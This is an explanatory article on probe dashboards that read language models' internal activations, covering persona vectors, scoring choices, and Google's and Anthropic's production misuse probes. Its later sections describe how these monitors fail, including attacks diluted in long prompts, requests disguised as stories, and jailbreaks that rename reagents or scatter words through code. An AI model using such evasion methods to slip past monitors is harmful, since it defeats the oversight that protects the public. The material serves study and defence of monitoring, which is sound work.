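# Interpretability probes in dashboards for monitoring language models

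## What is a probe dashboard?

A probe dashboard uses gauges, charts or alarms to show how strongly particular concepts register in a language model's internal computations while the model runs. Most other monitoring tools analyze the text the model produces instead.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built a probe dashboard at the MIT Media Lab. The screen shows a chat window on the right and a round chart on the left. The chart has twelve wedges, one for each pole of six paired traits: sycophantic or honest, toxic or respectful, romantic or platonic, empathetic or unempathetic, robotic or human-like, and sophisticated or simplistic. A wedge grows outward as the model's internal state moves toward that pole. A panel below plots one trait over the whole conversation, with a dot for each turn. When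 a user writes, for example, "I have been feeling lonely recently," the program recalculates every wedge before the chatbot begins to reply. If the romantic wedge has changed most since the previous turn, its outline pulses and the notice "Behavioral Swing: Romantic" appears beneath the user's message.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, each of which changes the numbers. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a dashboard that displays a chatbot's internal estimates of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The chatbot runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B,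 in which each activation holds 5,120 numbers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds to a list of numbers for each token without replacing it. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) calls this running total the residual stream. If r is the stream before a layer, the layer computes an output Δ from r and adds it, so the stream becomes r + Δ. Attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, alternate with feed-forward layers, which work on each token separately. After the last layer, a final multiplication converts the stream into a score for every token that could come next. A program with access to the model can copy the stream at any depth, and a probe dashboard uses those copies.

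### Probes and concept directions

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from the combination of numbers in a model's activation. A single number rarely corresponds to one concept that a person could name, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. To make a probe, a researcher collects texts with known labels, such as sycophantic and honest answers, records the model's activations for them, and trains the classifier to predict the label from the activation alone. Using the probe doesn't change the model's behaviour. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the name for classifiers that they trained separately from the network under study, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points at once.

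Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. If activations had only two numbers, you could plot each activation as a dot, and the probe would be a straight line with most of the dots from sycophantic answers on one side and most of the dots from honest answers on the other. The arithmetic is the same for real activations, which have thousands of numbers.

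A concept direction is a direction in a model's activation space along which a concept becomes stronger. Researchers can find one without training a classifier by averaging the activations over responses that show a trait, then subtracting the average over responses that show its opposite. Karny and colleagues obtained their six directions this way. When the concept is a character trait, the direction is called a persona vector. Adding a direction to the model's activations, instead of measuring them against it, changes how the model behaves. This is called steering.

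### Why a linear rule can work

The success of such a simple rule needs explaining, since a transformer also performs many nonlinear operations. Early hints came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older models assigned to whole words. Subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if gender were a fixed direction. But the pattern was inconsistent. GloVe embeddings gave the correct answer for 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. Based on this and many later experiments, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim of linear structure makes sense only for a stated model, layer, concept and set of test data.

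How a concept is defined can affect how well a probe detects it. Lee and colleagues describe a small network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes for telling black stones from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The network had encoded the board relative to the player whose turn it was. A gauge may therefore perform badly because it is labelled with the wrong concept, even though the model represents a closely related one.

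Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear reading succeeds because of the transformer's architecture. Several of the parts that pass information along in a transformer, including the final step that scores the next token, are linear maps of the residual stream. If one of these maps extracts a concept by a weighted sum, two activations from different contexts that should give the same result must match in what the sum measures, though they can differ in everything else. So the concept has to occupy the same direction, or the same small set of directions, in every context.

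One test of the idea used a two-layer transformer trained on division in modular arithmetic, with a nonlinear final step. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. The probe did succeed in training runs where the network happened to learn a regular, circular arrangement of the numbers.

The argument is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it applies only to concepts that some linear part of the model can already extract. Experiments still have to show whether sycophancy or deception is such a concept. Saurez and colleagues exempt information that travels through nonlinear gating, such as attention's selection of earlier tokens. Some concepts also don't fit a single direction. Lee and colleagues list models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers used in addition along a spiral. No one can yet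 explain why one concept has a usable direction in a given model and layer while another has none, so designers have to test every probe on the model it will monitor.

### Readings and alarms

A reading is the score from a probe or concept direction, as shown on the dashboard. Some dashboards only display readings. Others also compare each reading with a threshold, and the system raises an alarm when the reading is above it. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that trigger an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do.

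For example, a probe might give two harmful conversations readings of 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones readings of 0.7 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 flags both harmful conversations (a detection rate of 100%) and one of the two harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 50%). A threshold of 0.8 flags neither harmless conversation, but it misses the harmful one with a reading of 0.6, so the detection rate falls to 50%.

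The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a probe ranks cases, without using a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the example, a harmful conversation can be paired with a harmless one in four ways. The harmful one scores higher in three of these pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

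### The proposal for AI instruments

The argument for showing chatbot users readings of a model's internal state dates from May 2023, a few months after the press reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had berated users. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) noted that cars have gas gauges and ovens have thermometers, and argued that a system as complex as a language model needs instruments too. Their example was the Tesla touchscreen, which draws the vehicles and lanes that the car's software has inferred. Tesla's engineers designed that picture of the road into the system, but Viégas and Wattenberg conjectured that neural networks form comparable models of their surroundings without anyone designing them, and that researchers could learn to extract and display these models.

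They identified two such models as useful in almost any application. The user model is what the system represents about the person it is talking to. Portuguese can reveal part of this model because speakers must usually choose a grammatical gender for the person they address. In one dialogue, ChatGPT used masculine forms until the user mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to feminine ones. The system model is what the system represents about itself, such as whether it is currently producing fact or fiction. Their mock-up showed both models in a plain panel beside the dialogue and highlighted in orange any value that had just changed sharply. The pulsing wedge in the MIT interface also marks such changes.

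Gauges can be useful even though a chatbot can answer questions about itself. Viégas and Wattenberg argued that people attend to faces and gestures as well as words, and that a system may hold information it cannot or will not express. Chen and colleagues add the more practical point that language models are unreliable when asked how they arrived at an answer and often give convincing but spurious accounts.

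Errors in the display itself are harder to dismiss. Viégas and Wattenberg returned to the Tesla example, noting that the cars on the screen sometimes jump between lanes at a stop light, which reminds the driver that the software is fallible. A reading that is wrong but steady gives the user no such reminder.

The essay describes its argument as "tentative and untested". The researchers had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of a user model or a system model in any large system. A year later, TalkTuner, which they developed with Chen and other colleagues, provided some evidence for a user model.

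In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) restated their case in light of that work. The subtitle adds models of the world to those of the user and the system, although the 2023 essay had already allowed for domain-specific models, such as a coding assistant's model of the programming language and style it is following. The new material concerns control and regulation. Speedometers made it practical to set speed limits, and Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that standards could likewise refer to readings from AI systems. Those readings are not yet as standardized as the analogy implies. Every speedometer measures the same quantity, whereas Karny and colleagues had to rescale their scores before a user could compare even two traits within one model.

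### Developers, reviewers and users

Both essays focus on the person in the conversation, but two other groups can use the same readings to make different decisions. Developers who train a model look at readings across thousands of conversations or across successive versions. If the average sycophancy reading rises after a round of training, they have to decide whether to change the training data, repeat the round or hold back the release. They have time to investigate and can check a suspicious reading against other tests.

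A reviewer who handles alarms goes through flagged conversations from a deployed system and decides whether to dismiss each one, block it or pass it to someone more senior. The threshold matters more than the gauge for this work because it determines how many harmless conversations the reviewer has to check and how many harmful ones the reviewer never sees.

Users see only their own conversation. If the sycophancy reading rises, they might discount the chatbot's praise, rephrase the question more neutrally or ask someone else. In TalkTuner, they can also correct the estimate of who they are. Few users can independently check the reading. They also have limited attention for it, and Karny and colleagues kept to six traits to avoid overwhelming them.

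### Text classifiers and research browsers

A text classifier judges only a model's visible text, so it can monitor any model whose output the operator can see. A probe needs the model's activations, so both the MIT and the TalkTuner teams worked with openly available models. But a probe can give a reading before the reply begins, with little extra computation, and it may detect something that the text does not show. Karny and colleagues give the example of a model that favours a user's bias over accuracy without this showing in its answer.

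They give that example as an illustration and do not report observing it. Their directions also depend on judgements of text. They used a second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to read the responses, discarded those that did not visibly express the trait, and computed each direction from the rest. A direction derived from open sycophancy may or may not detect the concealed kind.

Interpretability researchers also use screens that can look similar. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) built LM-Debugger for the older model GPT-2. It shows how a single prediction develops from layer to layer. For the input "This book is for", the leading candidates for the next word in the first half of the network concern purposes, such as "sale". From the twelfth of 24 layers they shift toward readers, and by the end they include "beginners" and "adults". Researchers can then switch individual components on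 or off. For "My wife is working as a", GPT-2's top predictions were "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress". After the team switched on two components associated with software, the list began with "software" and "programmer".

Neuronpedia, an open-source platform, supports this kind of browsing on a much larger scale, with pages for 8.6 million neurons in ten models. Its launch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia*, calls some of its pages "feature dashboards", where a feature is a pattern of activation that an algorithm has picked out and a researcher wants to interpret. Someone who opens such a page starts from a component and tries to work out which concept it represents. On a probe dashboard, the designer has already chosen the concept, and the viewer wants to know how strongly it is present now. Neuronpedia also hosts probes, and one of its demonstrations tracks a model's drift away from its usual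 assistant persona.

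## How does an activation become a number on a screen?

A probe dashboard reduces activations of several thousand numbers to a single score for a concept. The designer picks and defines the concept, writes contrasting prompts, collects and filters the model's responses, and fits a direction or probe to the activations. To get a reading, the designer then chooses a layer and one or more tokens, combines the scores if there are several, and rescales the result to fit a gauge. The viewer doesn't see these choices, but each of them can change the reading.

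### From a description to contrasting prompts

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of a paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, describes an automated pipeline for extracting a concept direction. Given the name of a trait, such as "evil", and a plain-language description, the pipeline generates prompts that elicit the trait and prompts that elicit its opposite. It runs both sets through the model and computes the direction, called a persona vector, from the difference in activations. The researchers focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in two small open models. They also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism, and argue that the method can in principle handle any trait that someone can define.

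The MIT Media Lab has built two interfaces with this method, and the one with the pulsing wedges is the second. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) presented the first, which predicts a custom chatbot's personality from its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation begins. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of system prompts for each of eight traits. In one pair for empathy, one prompt asked for deep understanding and genuine care, while the other told the model to focus on facts and dismiss the person's emotions as irrelevant. For each trait, Claude also wrote 40 questions likely to bring out the trait or its opposite, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost their job. Answering all 40 questions under each of the ten prompts gives 400 responses per trait.

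Adding another trait takes little work when a language model writes the prompts. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits, with 40 elicitation prompts for each. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 275 roles, such as "editor" and "jester", and generated 1,200 responses for each. The choice of model to write the prompts seems to matter little, since *PERSONA* (2026) reports that vectors still steered a model well when small open models had written them.

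The form of the prompts matters more. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) compared seven types of prompt for the same behaviours and found that the resulting vectors pointed in different directions, although they steered the model about equally well. This is a bigger problem for a dashboard than for steering, because two sycophancy gauges built from different prompts could give different readings for the same reply.

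*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) checked its sycophantic responses for three forms of the trait: validating the user's emotions, avoiding direct criticism of a problematic view, and accepting a premise without challenge. Emotional validation was rare, which the paper attributes partly to the prompts. A gauge built from such responses might respond weakly to a chatbot that flatters a user's feelings, though most people would call that sycophancy.

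### Collecting and filtering responses

Models do not always behave as the prompts ask, so the pipeline filters their responses. In the persona vectors method, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe it, a second language model scores each response from 0 to 100 on how well it expresses the intended trait and how coherent it is. The pipeline keeps only responses that pass both tests. For the 2025 MIT interface, Karny and colleagues kept responses to empathetic prompts that scored above 50 for empathy and responses to unempathetic prompts that scored below 50. A response to an empathetic prompt counted the same whether it scored 51 or 95.

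Filtering is hardest for the traits that matter most for safety. In the 2026 MIT interface, the first directions for toxicity and sycophancy performed poorly. Llama, the model under study, had refused many of the requests, which left fewer usable examples, and the judge had misclassified some of the subtler responses. Karny and colleagues fixed both problems by generating five responses for each combination of prompt and question and switching to a stronger judge, GPT-4.1. Without validation, the interface would have displayed the faulty directions on gauges that looked just as precise.

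### Difference of means or logistic regression

After filtering, the persona vectors method averages each response's activations at a given layer over all the response's tokens. If μ₊ is the mean of these averages for the trait and μ₋ is the mean for its opposite, the persona vector is v = μ₊ − μ₋.

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, starts from the same labelled activations but solves a different problem. It looks for a list of weights w and a constant b that predict the label of each example. The predicted probability that an activation a shows the trait is

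p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)),

where the dot product w·a is the weighted sum that every linear probe computes. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The difference of means ignores how well it separates individual examples, whereas logistic regression optimises exactly that.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, sycophancy adds 1 to the first, and formal language adds 3 to both. A casual and a formal sycophantic reply have the activations (1, 0) and (4, 3), and a casual and a formal honest reply have (0, 0) and (3, 3). The difference of means is (1, 0), so the score is the first number, which is 1 and 4 for the sycophantic replies and 0 and 3 for the honest ones. The formal honest reply scores higher than the casual sycophantic one, and the AUROC is 0.75. Logistic regression can find the weights (1, −1), which cancel the effect of formality.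 Both sycophantic replies then score 1, both honest ones score 0, and the AUROC is 1.

The advantage depends on formality affecting both numbers equally. If the dashboard later meets a kind of formal language that raises only the second number, the weights (1, −1) wrongly lower the reading, while the reading from the difference of means is unaffected. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) cites a finding by Marks and Tegmark that the difference of means works better under distribution shift. The difference of means also needs less data. When logistic regression has thousands of weights to fit and only a few hundred responses, many sets of weights can usually separate the examples perfectly, and most of them will reflect accidents of the sample. Researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights and must choose its strength.

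The two methods can perform almost equally well. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared them on medical questions written in several styles, using the same training data, layer and test questions. The mean AUROC was 0.721 for logistic regression and 0.724 for the difference of means. This comparison covers only one task, and Karny and colleagues acknowledge that a trained probe might have captured the traits they studied more faithfully than the simpler method they chose.

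A logistic regression probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, which a gauge can display directly, though the number has to be calibrated before it can be called a probability. A difference-of-means probe outputs a score with no natural maximum, so the designer has to choose one for the gauge.

### Choosing the layer

The program can compute a separate direction at every layer, but the directions are not interchangeable. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measured how much a concept's direction changes between layers, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. Over 17 concepts in 29 models, the similarity between the directions at the first and last layers where a concept takes shape averaged only 0.285. Estimation error was far too small to explain this. A dashboard should therefore take its activations from the same layer at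 which it computed the direction.

Henry also found that in 69% of cases, directions from just after such a stretch of layers beat those from the layer where the two groups of examples were furthest apart. But they beat directions from control layers at similar depth in only 53% of cases, no better than chance, so the benefit came from reading later in the network, not from any special layer. Henry works independently and withdrew several claims from the first version of this preprint, so the exact figures are provisional.

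Most designers choose a layer by convention or by trial. Lu and colleagues used the middle layer. Both MIT teams tested every layer and kept the one with the best average result across all traits. This was layer 20 of Llama-3.2-3B in 2025 and layer 11 of the larger Llama-3.1-8B in 2026. Using one layer for every trait keeps the system simple, but that layer may not be the best for each of them.

Trying every layer and reporting the best one also inflates the result. If a designer tests 30 worthless probes, the best will probably beat chance by luck. Choosing the layer on one set of examples and reporting the result on another avoids this problem. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which looks for signs of correct and incorrect answers in language models, reports the best AUROC across layers and states that it used no further held-out data to choose the layer.

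### One token or many

A reply of 200 tokens has 200 activations at the chosen layer, and the probe scores each one. The gauge shows only one number, so the designer can take the mean, the maximum or the last token's score. These methods can rank the same replies differently. The table shows three invented replies of five tokens each.

| Reply | Token scores | Mean | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
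| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The mean measures how strongly a reply expresses the concept overall, and it ranks the steady reply B first. The maximum measures whether the concept appears strongly anywhere, so it picks out the single spike in reply A. The last token's score measures the model's state at the end of the reply, and it ranks reply C first because C's score has been climbing. A user who wants to know whether a chatbot is generally flattering needs the mean, while a reviewer looking for one dangerous instruction in a long answer would do better with the maximum.

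In a long reply, the mean can hide a few high scores. If 20 of 2,000 tokens score high, they are only 1% of the tokens averaged and may barely raise the mean. The maximum, by contrast, tends to rise with length because every token is another chance of a high score. If each harmless token had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a 10-token reply would cross it about 10% of the time and a 100-token reply about 63% of the time.

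Because of attention, the activation for the final token of a user's message can reflect the whole conversation. Karny and colleagues read that token in the 2026 interface because it comes immediately before the reply, and because averaging over the conversation would weight its parts differently from the way the model does. Anthropic found that persona vectors already respond at this point. But a score taken before the reply cannot reflect flattery that begins halfway through it. The MIT gauge can reflect that change only after the user's next message.

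Lu and colleagues instead average over all the tokens in each turn to track how far a chatbot has moved from its usual assistant persona. Their score comes later and reflects what the model has just done, while the MIT score is closer to a forecast.

Building the direction also involves a choice of tokens. *Persona Matters* (2026) computed three versions of each vector, using the average over the prompt, the average over the response and the last token of the prompt. The MIT interfaces build the direction from averages over responses but apply it to a single token of a prompt. A direction built in one setting may not work in the other, so the designer has to test it.

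The token's position also affects accuracy. In the medical tests, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* found a lower AUROC at the first token of the answer than at the last token of the question. The difference of means also outperformed logistic regression by more at the first answer token, by 0.027 overall and by 0.118 in one style of writing.

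### The two MIT formulas

With a direction v and an activation a, the program can compute a score. In the 2025 interface, Karny and colleagues used

s = a·v / ‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v: the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In the 2026 interface, Karny and colleagues divided by the square of the length:

s = a·v / ‖v‖².

If v = (3, 4) and a = (2, 1), the dot product is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, and the length of v is √(9 + 16) = 5. The 2025 formula gives 10 / 5 = 2, and the 2026 formula gives 10 / 25 = 0.4.

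Both scores measure how far a extends in the direction of v. The 2025 score is in the units of the activation, while the 2026 score is in multiples of the length of v, so 0.4 means four tenths of that length. Because v is the difference between the average for the trait and the average for its opposite, those two averages are always 1 apart under the 2026 formula. Under the 2025 formula they are ‖v‖ apart, and ‖v‖ varies from trait to trait. If the vector for empathy has length 5 and the one for toxicity has length 1, moving halfway from the opposite's average to the trait's average adds 2.5 to the empathy score and 0.5 to the toxicity score under the 2025 formula. Under the 2026 formula it adds 0.5 to each.

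### Rescaling and display

Neither formula gives a score that fits a gauge. To find the extremes of each trait for the 2025 interface, Karny and colleagues had Claude write 50 system prompts, each one to five sentences long, that expressed the trait or its opposite as strongly as possible. They then divided positive scores by the highest score obtained and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest, which gave a range from −1 to 1. If the highest score in the example is 4, the score of 2 becomes 2 / 4 = 0.5, and the gauge shows a value halfway between zero and its maximum.

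This step cancels the difference between the formulas. Under the 2026 formula, the highest score would shrink by the same factor, from 4 to 0.8, and 0.4 / 0.8 is still 0.5. For a given direction and activation, the height of a wedge therefore depends on the extreme prompts, not on whether the formula uses ‖v‖ or ‖v‖². If a more extreme prompt had scored 8, the same activation would have filled a quarter of the range, with no change in the model.

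The 2025 team noticed that shorter prompts scored higher than longer ones with the same content. They suggested that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but their formula reads only the final token, so this explanation does not fit and the cause is unknown. If a one-sentence prompt set the top of the scale, a longer prompt would therefore tend to look milder than it is. The scores were also stable only when prompts consisted of complete, properly punctuated sentences, which shows how much they depend on the final token.

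For the 2026 interface, Karny and colleagues set the ends of the scale to the highest and lowest scores from simulated conversations. They paired each extreme system prompt with 12 user messages, each designed to push the model strongly toward one pole of a trait, and ran the messages in ten random orders. Any score beyond these limits counts as full, so a user cannot tell a reply that just reaches the limit from one that goes far past it.

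Finally, the interfaces split each score between two labels. A score of 0.3 for empathy appears as 0.3 on the "empathetic" wedge and 0 on the "unempathetic" one, and a score of −0.3 appears the other way round. This treats zero as neutral, but in both MIT formulas zero only means that the activation is at right angles to the direction. Suppose unempathetic responses average 0.5 and empathetic ones 1.5. A score of 0.6 is close to the unempathetic average, yet the screen would show it as mild empathy. Subtracting the midpoint, here 1, would correct this, but neither formula includes that step.

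The two sides of a trait can also have different scales. If the extremes are 4 and −1, a raw score of 0.5 fills an eighth of its wedge, while a score of −0.5 fills half of the opposite wedge.

### How the MIT teams tested their scores

In 2025, Karny and colleagues asked Claude to write system prompts that expressed each trait at a level from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level, and checked whether the scores rose linearly with the requested level. They reported R², the share of the variation in the scores that a straight line accounts for. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, about 0.56 for sycophancy and for encouragement, and only 0.34 for hallucination. The team suggests that hallucination is harder to elicit consistently than a trait with a clear opposite. One chart showed all eight traits in the same style, so users had no visual cue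 that some scores were much less reliable.

In a larger test in 2026, Karny and colleagues used ten levels with ten prompts each and paired every prompt with each of 20 questions. R² was at least 0.90 for all six traits. The improvement over 2025 has several possible causes, because the team also changed the model and the set of traits, dropping hallucination. Both teams chose the layer with the highest average R² and reported results from the same prompts, which inflates the reported R² somewhat. This effect is probably small in the 2026 test, which had 2,000 scores per trait.

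A more serious weakness is that the tests compare each score with the level the researchers requested in a synthetic prompt, and a model does not always comply. If a prompt asks for toxicity at level 9 and Llama answers politely, a high toxicity score still counts as a success. Three people, one of them an author, rated 60 of the 2026 prompts, and their ratings differed from the requested level by an average of about one point on the ten-point scale. These ratings confirm that the prompts expressed the intended levels, but not that the chatbot then behaved that way. A test against behaviour in real conversations would be considerably stronger.

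Anthropic came closer to such a test. Its researchers also used system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, but they compared the readings with the responses that followed. Readings for the evil vector tended to be high when the model was about to give an evil answer. The prompts were still artificial, and a link found across such a wide range of instructions may be weaker in the ordinary conversations that a dashboard mostly monitors.

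The 2026 team also measured how much a single message changes each score. In simulated conversations with an ordinary assistant, messages designed to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by an average of 0.66, while messages designed to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. The model may have resisted the sycophancy messages, or the sycophancy direction may be less sensitive to them, and this test can't show which explanation is right. Because the interface highlights whichever trait has changed most, users will probably see many notices about empathy and few about sycophancy.

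## What do model developers monitor with probes today?

Google and Anthropic have published the methods behind some of their probes, with test results and a few figures from real traffic. They have published very little about the screens their staff use, so outsiders can't tell what a reviewer sees when a reading crosses the threshold. Developers could use the published measurements to examine live traffic, a training run, a long conversation, a set of rules, or a model awaiting release. Only the traffic probes are documented as part of a product. Anthropic also examines activations in its pre-release audits, and the other tools are research prototypes.

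### Live traffic: the Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The task is difficult because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. In the team's data, "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" counts as an attack, while a question about how hackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach counts as harmless.

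The team trained most of its probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on data from other sources. For two of the tests, the team padded prompts with code from public repositories. One used harmless coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the other, the team hid an attack at the start of the prompt, at the end or just before the last repository.

The simplest probe, a linear one that averages its scores over all tokens, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. In a 900,000-token prompt, a 50-token request makes up less than 0.01% of the tokens averaged.

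An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. From each token's activation it computes a score s and a weight w, and its reading is the weighted average

Σws / Σw.

The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks, probably because the many harmless tokens diluted the weight of the harmful ones. If a prompt contains 20 harmful tokens, each with 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, they carry 91% of the total weight in a prompt of 2,000 tokens but 2% in a prompt of 900,000. In one passage, Kramár and colleagues describe the probe's problem as raising too many alarms on long inputs, but its false-positive rate on ordinary long prompts was 0.0%.

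The MultiMax probe has several scoring rules, called heads. Each head keeps only its highest token score, and the probe adds these scores together, so padding a prompt with extra text cannot dilute them. But the highest scores still tend to rise as prompts get longer. One MultiMax probe missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of those ordinary prompts.

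The team chose a compromise, the "max of rolling means" attention probe. It slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes the attention-weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest average. Harmless code elsewhere in the prompt therefore does not lower the score of the window that contains the attack.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Weighted error |
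|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Max of rolling means (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

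The last column combines the error rates from all the test sets, including some that the table leaves out. It weights a false alarm on traffic unrelated to security ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google wants to almost never flag ordinary users. A developer with other priorities could rank the probes differently.

Training directly on long prompts also solved the problem but was 22 times as expensive, because activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory. The selected probe had nearly the same weighted error after training only on short prompts.

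The team also searched for designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the best-scoring versions are kept. The search tested about 2,500 designs and produced ones similar to MultiMax, although the team had not provided the idea. The best design had a weighted error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's.

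The probes built by Kramár and colleagues come close to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and beat the smaller Flash Lite, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers also write that one variant outperforms all the language models they tested, but their results don't support this, since that variant has a weighted error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro.

Probes are weaker against disguised requests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them, and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

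### Passing uncertain cases to a text classifier

A probe takes so little compute that a developer can run it on every prompt and save the text classifier for difficult cases. Kramár and colleagues call this a cascade and give it two thresholds. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the system would accept a prompt that scores 0.05, flag one that scores 0.95, and send one that scores 0.5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a decision.

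A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything had a lower weighted error than Flash alone. The error was lowest when Flash judged about 8% of prompts and rose when it judged more, which suggests that the probe and the text classifier make partly different mistakes. But the uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

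The probes in the Gemini study monitor only the user's messages, including the earlier turns of a conversation, and not the reply as the model writes it. They therefore cannot catch a dangerous answer to a request that looks innocent. The team lists probes for outputs as future work.

Kramár and colleagues state that their findings "directly informed" Google's deployment of cyber-misuse probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. The error rates in the table come from the team's test sets, so those of the deployed probes may differ.

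### Live traffic: Anthropic's exchange classifiers

At about the same time, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a monitor at Anthropic that checks the request and the reply together for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's older system judged requests and replies separately, and attackers exploited this. Some instructed Claude to call reagents "food flavorings", which made the reply look harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. Others scattered the words of a question across code and had the model reassemble them.

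The new system starts with a linear probe that scores every token as Claude generates it. The probe combines activations from all layers, unlike the single-layer probes in the Gemini study. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a text classifier with four billion parameters.

Training a probe to score a reply as it appears is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. An exchange that begins innocently and ends with weapons advice counts as harmful from its first token, so ordinary training would raise the scores for the innocent beginning too. Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's error by e^z, where z is the probe's score before conversion to a probability. If the beginning scores −4 and the harmful part scores 3, a token in the harmful part counts e⁷ times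 as much, or about 1,100 times, and the low scores at the beginning add almost nothing to the training loss. In a harmless exchange, the same rule gives nearly all the weight to any tokens the probe confidently misjudges as harmful, and training lowers their scores.

The team also averages scores over 16 consecutive tokens in training, so that one odd token cannot trigger an alarm. When the probe is in use, they instead take a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, for the same reason.

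The probe missed roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, nearly matching a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone, and better than averaging the scores of two text classifiers, which were more alike.

In the complete system, if the probe's score is above the threshold, the exchange goes to the text classifier. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the text classifier. The system can therefore allow an exchange based on the probe alone, but it needs the text classifier to refuse one. Google's cascade can do either based on the probe alone.

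Anthropic measured the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. More than 99% of what the probe escalated therefore fell below the final threshold. This is tolerable only because an escalation uses some computation and does not interrupt the user.

These figures come from a shadow deployment, in which a system processes real traffic without acting on its decisions, so they do not measure how users respond to its refusals. Cunningham and colleagues also write that the system "is used to guard" Claude Sonnet 4.5.

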